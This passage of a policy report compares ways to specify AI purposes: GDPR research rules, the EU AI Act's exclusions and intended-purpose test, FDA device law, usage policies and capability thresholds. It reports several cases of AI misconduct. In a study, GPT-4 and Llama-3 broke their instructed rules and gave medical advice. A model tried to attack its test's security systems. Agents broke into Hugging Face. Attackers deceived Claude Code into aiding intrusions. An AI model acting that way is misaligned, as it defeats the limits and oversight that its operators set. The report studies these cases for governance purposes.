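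The complaint is somewhat overstated. A controller must be able to demonstrate at any time that it complies with the GDPR, and the compatibility test applies when it turns research data to a commercial purpose. But the test only helps if somebody notices that the purpose has changed, and a laboratory that gradually becomes a product company may never make a decision that looks like a change of purpose. Manab proposes requiring a new assessment whenever an organisation changes its funding or legal form, or releases a product, which would provide fixed dates on which to check.

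Other respondents worry that the factors are too strict. Adamczuk (2026), in *EDPB Draft Guidelines comments*, warns that they could become a legal definition in practice and exclude legitimate industrial development, AI research and citizen science. Adamczuk wants the EDPB to clarify that they are only illustrative. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, is also concerned about the factors' practical effect and contrasts them with the broad wording of Recital 159. It notes that the Frascati Manual counts experimental development as well as basic and applied research.

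Under the draft, a project can qualify without meeting every factor, so none of these groups is excluded outright. But a small company or an amateur scientist might find it expensive to justify a missing factor, while a large developer can pay for an ethics board and a university partner. A sincere amateur could therefore be rejected and a well-advised company accepted. Legislators may eventually replace the factors, since the EU is negotiating a definition of scientific research for the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes this definition as the first, and Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* seeks to amend it.

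### The UK definition

Section 67 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, defines scientific research as "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or non-commercial. This includes technological development and demonstration if they can reasonably be described as scientific. Public health studies qualify only if they are in the public interest.

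The wording is circular, so a lot depends on how the regulator applies it. A February draft of the ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026) proposed four criteria. The work should aim at a meaningful improvement that benefits a whole field of science or technology, use a scientific method, tackle a problem whose answer is not obvious even to experts, and produce knowledge that others could use. The ICO also listed evidence that work is not research, such as that it merely tweaks an existing technology, that the only uncertainty is whether customers will buy the product, or that the organisation uses the data to make decisions about the people they describe.

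The ICO's draft differs most from the EDPB on publication. It requires researchers to produce knowledge that they *could* share, but they do not have to publish it. Documenting the method or applying for a patent counts in their favour. In one example, a company that verifies people's identities finds that its face recognition works less well for some groups. It studies how to reduce the bias and uses the results only to improve its algorithm. The ICO considers this scientific research, although the example mentions no university, outside reviewer or paper. Under the EDPB's factors, the same company would have trouble showing transparency and independence.

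Commercial pretraining also has a better chance of qualifying as scientific research in the UK. A developer trying a new training method could point to real technical uncertainty and keep good records of what it learned, but it would still have to show that the work benefits the field and not just the company. A developer using a known method with more data would have a weaker case, because copying and tweaking count against research status under the ICO's draft.

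The ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), final guidance updated in November, confirms that commercial research can qualify. It also says that people can consent to broader areas of related research if researchers follow the relevant ethical and methodological standards.

UK law treats reuse for research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, unless the controller collected the data on the basis of consent. Research is not on the short list of purposes for which such data can be reused, as the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* show. A researcher would normally need new consent, unless the original consent was broad enough. The effect on AI is slightly perverse, because a company may need new consent to study posts it collected with its users' consent, but not to study the same posts if it scraped them.

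### Research exclusions in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and models mainly as products. Most of its duties begin when a company puts a system into service or places a system or model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Act contains two exclusions for research and development.

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. The exclusion has no time limit, but the word "sole" makes it narrow. A model that a university builds only to study human decisions could qualify, but a commercial chatbot that chemists happen to use in their laboratory does not, as Recital 25 confirms.

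Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion covers ordinary product development as well as scientific work. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws still apply.

These exclusions are much easier for a developer to use than the research rules in the GDPR. The forum developer's pretraining would not count as scientific research under the EDPB's factors, but Article 2(8) covers it because the model is not yet on sale. The developer still had to state a purpose under the GDPR before it scraped any posts. The AI Act does not define scientific research either, and Wyber notes that no EU law currently does so in its operative provisions. It is therefore uncertain whether a laboratory that fails the EDPB's test could still rely on Article 2(6).

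### A powerful model used only inside its developer's laboratory

A company might train a very capable model and decide not to release it. Its staff could use the model every day to write code, run experiments and help design its successor. Whether the AI Act applies to this model is disputed, and its text supports arguments on both sides.

The definitions favour a company that keeps its general-purpose model to itself, because a "provider" is someone who develops such a model and places it on the market. The Act does cover putting something into service for one's own use, but it defines this only for AI systems, meaning complete applications, and not for models. An internal coding assistant may count as a system, but the strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, not to writing code. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping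 before market release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

Recital 97 gives some official support to each side. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation".

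People who think the Act applies can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release or use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. These duties would be of limited use if they applied only after release. A model can also do harm during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

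The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take a middle position. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines also date the start of a model's lifecycle to its main pretraining run, so a provider's duties to manage systemic risk can apply well before release. They do not bind the EU Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

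The answer therefore depends on what the company does with the model. If it uses the model to generate training data for a chatbot it sells in the EU, that internal use is arguably essential to the chatbot, so the Act would cover the model under the Commission's reading. If it uses the model to screen job applicants in Paris, that use affects people's rights, and the system built around the model would probably be high-risk as well.

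The most difficult case is a model that only helps researchers build later models. The word "always" in Recital 97 suggests that the Act should cover such a model if it poses a systemic risk. But a recital helps interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and the articles refer to providers who place models on the market. On the present wording, the company has the better argument that the Act does not apply, as long as the model stays in research. Relying on Article 2(8) for years would be less convincing, because that exclusion is for activity *prior to* release, and a model that does a company's daily work is no longer obviously being developed or tested.

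Location also matters, because a developer in California that uses an unreleased model only in its own offices has supplied nothing to the EU market. Even the Commission's broader reading would require some connection to a product offered in the EU or to the rights of people there.

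## Specifying by use: intended purpose, licences and usage policies

Under product law, a manufacturer's statement of what a product is for largely determines which safety rules apply. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to AI systems such as chatbots and programs that sort CVs. Developers do something similar by contract when they publish usage policies or attach conditions to a model's licence. The timing is easier than under the GDPR because the company makes its statement once it has a product to describe, long after it began collecting training data. But a general-purpose model can do many things that its seller never mentioned or expressly ruled out.

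### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Regulators identify the purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If the provider's advertisements promote a use, that use is part of the intended purpose even if the manual omits it.

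An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside body's approval under other EU safety laws, or a component that keeps such a product safe. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including robot-assisted surgery, sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep detailed documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

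The same model can be used in both high-risk and harmless systems. If one company uses the forum model to build a recipe finder and another uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, only the second system is high-risk. It would still be high-risk if a recruiter checked every ranking because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Commission's view is that human involvement does not affect a system's purpose.

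Annex III also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the forum developer's trait reports for insurers would probably be high-risk. The developer's service for finding security flaws is not on the list.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

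| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Rules for models with no particular purpose

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk. This works for a program with one purpose, but the developer of a language model would have had two bad options. It could say that the model had no particular purpose, and the model would then fall outside every high-risk category even if thousands of companies later used it to sort CVs. Or it could say that the model was for everything, and it would then have to prepare the model for every high-risk use before selling it. The companies building on the model would also have had duties, but only the developer would have known what data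 it had used and how it had tested the model.

The Council and the Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the chapter's rules apply to the model itself, whatever it is used for. Providers must document the model for regulators, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties.

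Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The test does not require anyone to state a purpose. Under the same guidelines, a customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on its account holders' letters will almost never reach that level, although it may still have duties for the *system* it builds.

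### Who is responsible for a high-risk use

A general-purpose chatbot is also a system, so someone must decide whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the classification depend on how the provider presents the chatbot. If the provider offers it as suitable for practically anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's website showed a manager using the chatbot to choose candidates.

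The draft, which is not binding even once adopted, therefore makes capability relevant to a test that is formally about use. But it also lets a company keep its chatbot out of the high-risk category by clearly excluding recruitment in its instructions, contracts and advertising, even though the chatbot can still rank CVs just as well.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

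Suppose an employer sets up a chatbot to rank the CVs it receives for every vacancy, although the chatbot's provider has excluded recruitment. Once the rules apply, the employer will probably count as the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It would then have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and check that the system complies with the Act. The original provider normally has to cooperate and share information, but Article 25(2) removes that duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

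Article 25 puts responsibility on the organisation that chose the use, which is partly fair. But the employer knows little about how the developer trained the model, and the exclusion that made the employer responsible also takes away its right to ask for that information. A large bank could negotiate for it, but a company with 50 staff probably could not, and may not realise that it has become a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

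### Medical devices and disclaimed uses

Medical device regulators have relied on intended use for decades, so their experience is a good test of the approach. US law defines a medical device partly as an instrument "intended for use in the diagnosis" or treatment of disease. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and tells people not to use it for medical advice can argue that its product is not a medical device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested what two such models did in practice.

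The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore not give specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in emergencies. They then asked for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded with the model in the role of an intern who did not know what to do. They ran five medical scenarios five times each, giving 25 responses per model for each type of request. In a second version, they added 48 examples from FDA guidance showing what does and does not count as a device.

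| Request | Instructions | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | Either version | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | Rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency | Rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern | Rules only | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern | Rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The models' answers followed the rules when little was at stake but often broke them in an emergency. The examples made no overall difference to the emergency answers, and the intern's plea was mostly unnecessary, since GPT-4 had already given device-like advice every time. A person might well want a chatbot to break this rule, since telling a bystander to give naloxone for an overdose is a specific treatment instruction but could save a life. Other advice, such as to insert an intravenous catheter, made sense only for trained staff.

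Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but one of their listed examples is Llama-3 recommending aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat. The study is also small, and both models are now old. It tested only written instructions, while a developer could also add filters or train the model to refuse. It is still good evidence that a statement of permitted use does not reliably limit what the model does, even when given directly to the model.

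Companies also seem to warn people less often than they used to. EMARKETER reports on a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical questions from 2022 carried a disclaimer, but only 1% of those from 2025 did. The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer.

### The FDA's position

The FDA does not have to accept a company's disclaimer. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their health records, and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (Martin and Peile, Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that ChatGPT Health is a medical device anyway, because the FDA can infer intended use from a product's design, how it is sold and what the company knows about its customers. The paper counts the lack of safeguards against diagnostic questions as part of the design.

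Their argument is plausible but goes further than it needs to. Knowing that some customers misuse a product is evidence of intent, but not proof. A company that makes kitchen knives knows that some people will use them as weapons, but doesn't intend them to. The case against ChatGPT Health is stronger than the case against an ordinary chatbot because OpenAI built it around medical records. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about chatbots that behave like therapists.

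The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for the agency's advisers, says that models that can serve many tasks, which it calls foundation models, are generally not intended as devices. It also acknowledges that a product's intended use can be hard to determine when the limits of its output are uncertain, and that the agency may struggle to assess the risk without a well-defined use.

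In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, including the rules Weissman and colleagues had given the models. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now generally not act against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Some answers that would have looked device-like in 2024 might therefore go unregulated today. The emergency answers probably would not, because the FDA still holds that a doctor has no time to review the basis for urgent advice. The guidance does not address AI specifically, nor does it address chatbots for the public.

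The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy. It suggests assessing risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting by itself, and by what happens if it is wrong. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model underneath. The model's developer could choose to file information about the model with the FDA for device makers to cite. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, which is what a company in OpenAI's position most needs to know.

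The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. These groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. MedTech Dive has found no medical device currently on the US market that uses generative AI in a regulated way.

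At least one tool built on a general-purpose model has a CE mark, the sign of conformity with EU product law. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes Prof Valmed, a decision-support tool that received the mark in 2025 as a moderate-risk device. It uses an OpenAI model to search a curated database of medical guidelines and published literature. A company can therefore meet use-based requirements with a general-purpose model if it builds a narrow product around the model and accepts responsibility for that product. This approach does much less to regulate the chatbots that millions of people already ask about their symptoms.

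### Usage policies for models offered as a service

Most developers restrict uses by contract as well. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as writing malware or giving tailored medical advice without a qualified professional. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can enforce its policy in roughly five steps:

1. The customer opens an account, accepts the policy and sometimes describes the planned use.
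2. Every request passes through the developer's servers, where automated classifiers score it for signs of a breach.
3. The developer blocks the clearest cases, and the model itself may refuse.
4. Reviewers examine the rest, looking at the account's other activity and at linked accounts.
5. The developer warns the customer, limits the service or closes the account, and may inform the police.

The fourth step is necessary because breaches are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 breaks the policy, and a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 95 that break the policy and 9,999 that comply with it. If the developer automatically closed every flagged account, it would be wrong about 99% of the time.

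Reviewers also have to infer a user's purpose from text. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from the program's author or from a thief. If a customer has built its own product on the model, the developer may see only the requests that product sends and know nothing about its users. Reading more of the conversations would help, but they contain personal data, so the developer also needs a specified purpose and a legal basis for the monitoring.

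A case that Anthropic made public in November 2025 shows both the value and the limits of this system. A group that Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and falsely told the model that they worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic detected the attack from what they did with the tool, investigated for about ten days and closed the accounts as it found them, but by then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

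Such reports cannot show how well customers comply overall, because they cover only the breaches that developers caught and chose to publish. Nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were.

### Licences for published models

When others run a model from its published parameters, the developer cannot screen their requests or close their accounts, but it can restrict how they use the model through the licence. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), used for models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, prohibit a list of uses, including giving medical advice, and require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions.

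To enforce such a licence, the developer first has to learn of the breach from someone else, perhaps a journalist or a former employee. It then has to identify the user, show that the user's product contains its model, and sue in a country whose courts will enforce the licence. It can ask websites that host copies to remove them, but it can't delete the user's copy. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects a model's parameters. If it doesn't, the developer may have no claim against someone who got the model from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

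Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no technical means of stopping it. The breach became known because the researchers had described their work in a published paper. A licence like this mainly affects organisations with lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect, which may include many of the hospitals and insurers whose uses matter most under the AI Act.

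A developer can also lose its open-source exemption by restricting how its model is used. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not treat a licence as free and open-source if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, though they permit narrow and proportionate restrictions for safety.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Even where a developer controls access, a powerful customer may refuse its terms. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of people in the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic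 sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The department had a reasonable argument that elected governments and the courts, not a software supplier, should decide which military operations are acceptable. Anthropic could answer that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that a supplier may decide what it sells. But specifying permitted uses in a contract restricts only a customer who needs that particular supplier, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. A restriction in public law would have applied to every supplier, but the government that objected to Anthropic's terms would have had to help pass it.

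### Uses that nobody declared

A fair objection to use-based rules is that a declared use binds only the person who declares it. A fraudster will lie about the intended use, and an employer may start using a model to rank job applicants without thinking of it as a new purpose.

But a legislator can attach duties to more than the declaration, and the AI Act already does so.

| Basis of the duty | Who has it | Example |
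|---|---|---|
| Declared use | Provider | A program sold for sorting CVs is high-risk |
| Foreseeable use | Provider | A chatbot presented as suitable for everything can be high-risk under the Commission's draft |
| Actual use | Whoever chooses the use | An employer that turns a chatbot into a recruitment system becomes its provider |

The Act's bans also depend partly on actual use. An employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, whatever uses are listed in the software's manual. And providers of high-risk systems must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose.

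This answers the objection as far as legal responsibility is concerned, since the employer cannot defend itself by saying that it declared nothing. A duty based on actual use is harder to enforce, because a regulator usually learns of the use after the harm and, with published models, may never learn of it.

Duties based on foreseeable use apply earlier, while the provider can still change the product. Any provider can foresee that people will ask a chatbot about chest pain. The provider can also foresee that customers might use the forum model to guess strangers' illnesses, but it can learn how accurate the guesses are only by testing. A duty based on foreseeable use therefore needs an accompanying duty to test.

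## Specifying by capability: thresholds that trigger safeguards

Capability thresholds are meant to establish in advance which test results should concern a developer and what it must do about them. A duty to test a model achieves little if the developer doesn't know both. The developer describes a dangerous ability, often before any model has it, and promises stronger safeguards once tests suggest that a model does. The promise applies even if the developer never meant to offer the ability and its terms of service prohibit its use.

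OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a good example because one of its models reached the highest level in 2026.

The process starts with a harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks,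 and AI that speeds up AI research.

The next step is to work out what a model must be able to do to cause the harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes this as finding the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and then defining the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines two levels. A model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if, without human guidance, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened (especially well-protected) critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches the Critical level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on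 a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI can't test this by letting a model attack real hospitals, so it uses substitutes. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the level. Experts then investigate where necessary. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. A group of senior staff reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leadership.

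OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how this worked for Astra. OpenAI's experts gave it source code, ordinary research tools and a goal, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a copy of a widely used browser that lacked some of the released version's protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

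Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got less clear results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the system card describes only two such attacks in any detail. OpenAI still concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. This was sensible, because wrongly judging a model safe could do far more harm than wrongly judging it dangerous, which wastes some time and money. But the evidence was mixed, and another developer could have reached a different conclusion from the same results.

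### Safeguards and retesting

A model at OpenAI's High capability level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. But the 2025 framework listed no safeguards for cyberattack capability at the Critical level, and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused any work on the model that fell short of stricter security rules, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks,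 up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors could stop suspicious activity, and only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the revision as future work. OpenAI therefore designed many of the safeguards while it was finding out how capable the model was. Google may also choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one. Developers have found it easier to describe a dangerous ability in advance than to decide how to recognise or respond to it.

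Developers also have to test again when a model changes or people can use it in new ways. OpenAI requires an assessment of every new frontier model it plans to release. It also requires a new assessment of an existing model if a change in how people can use it, which could include letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its parameters, makes the old assessment unreliable. Google reassesses a new version if it has gained abilities that could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe.

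### Different lists, and promises that depend on competitors

The three companies have chosen different capabilities.

| Developer | Main capabilities with thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; stealth and awareness of its own situation |
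| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Google includes manipulation but calls its threshold exploratory. Anthropic's main thresholds do not include cyberattacks. Such disagreement is reasonable in a young field, but it means two equally dangerous models could trigger different safeguards because different companies made them.

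The promises have also become less firm. Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI describes it, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax a safeguard if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI announces the change and the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

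Anthropic's argument is serious, but it supports putting thresholds into law more than weakening them. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful company would not be at a competitive disadvantage for keeping its commitments.

### The EU's systemic-risk class

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the class, taking into account factors such as its test results and number of users.

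Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show another way that they comply.

The Code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. For each risk, the provider generally defines tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. OpenAI does something similar voluntarily, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet these legal duties, repeats the wording of the company's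 Critical cyber threshold as the top tier.

Signatories must also assess propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. When testing Astra, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could instead attack the surrounding security systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did, although Astra was much the better hacker. A threshold based only on capability would have treated Astra as the more dangerous model in every respect.

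### Why the laws count training computation

A legislator who wants dangerous models tested before release has to decide which developers must run the tests. It can't use the test results for this, because they don't exist yet. Training computation is a practical substitute because a developer can calculate it from its plans. For a typical language model, the formula is roughly:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Its developer knows before training begins that the model will exceed the EU's limit. A regulator can also check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran, without judging how capable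 the model is.

Computation predicts a model's average error well but predicts particular skills much less well. For example, if the exponent α in the scaling law were 0.05, ten times as much computation would reduce the avoidable part of the error by about 11%, but we couldn't infer from that figure whether the model had learned to break into a browser.

Training computation also becomes a worse guide to capability over time. Better training methods and data let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, and developers can improve a small model considerably by training it on a larger one's answers. After training, better tools and longer reasoning can improve a model's results without adding to its training computation. A fixed threshold on training computation will therefore exclude some smaller models with dangerous skills and include large ones that are far less capable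 than the best.

These weaknesses would be serious if a high figure led straight to a ban. They matter less when it leads to a duty to test, because the tests can show that a large model is fairly harmless. But the tests cannot correct the opposite mistake, since nobody has to test a dangerous model below the limit unless a regulator happens to notice it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations. The strictest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law itself does not define dangerous capability levels, so a developer that sets its own thresholds too high may not have broken the law, though it can be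 fined for ignoring them.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the dates and penalties for New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
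| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The audits in Illinois could make the biggest difference. A developer currently writes its own thresholds, chooses its own tests and interprets the results. An auditor could at least check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and acted on what it found. But if the auditor can only compare the developer's conduct with its own framework, a developer with a weak framework will pass easily.

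Few other places regulate models in this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Their prohibitions concerned what somebody does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues point out that a ban on conduct usually cannot be enforced until somebody has caused harm.

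### How a threshold differs from a statement of purpose

A capability threshold and a data protection purpose statement can mention the same ability. The purpose statement describes what the developer expects to offer, while the threshold describes what the developer must act on if it finds it in the model, even unexpectedly.

| | Statement of purpose | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Abilities the developer expects or can foresee | Abilities that could cause severe harm |
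| When it takes effect | When the developer collects the data | When tests suggest that a model has reached the level |
| Main effect | Limits what the developer may do with personal data | Requires safeguards for the model |
| If an ability is missing | The developer may have informed people badly | Nobody may test for the ability |
| Models it covers | Those trained on personal data | Those that are large or capable enough |

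The CNIL's list of reasonably foreseeable capabilities comes closest to combining the two, particularly because the CNIL recommends naming the riskiest ones. But its formula does not require the developer to test for those capabilities or to do anything in particular if they turn out to be strong.

A threshold handles uncertainty better than a purpose statement because the developer doesn't have to predict how good its model will be, only recognise that a certain level of a certain skill would be dangerous. For example, a developer may foresee that its model will find software flaws, but not how well. That makes a purpose statement difficult to write, but with a threshold the developer can determine the model's skill later by testing. Abilities that nobody foresaw remain a problem for both.

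### The forum model's two abilities

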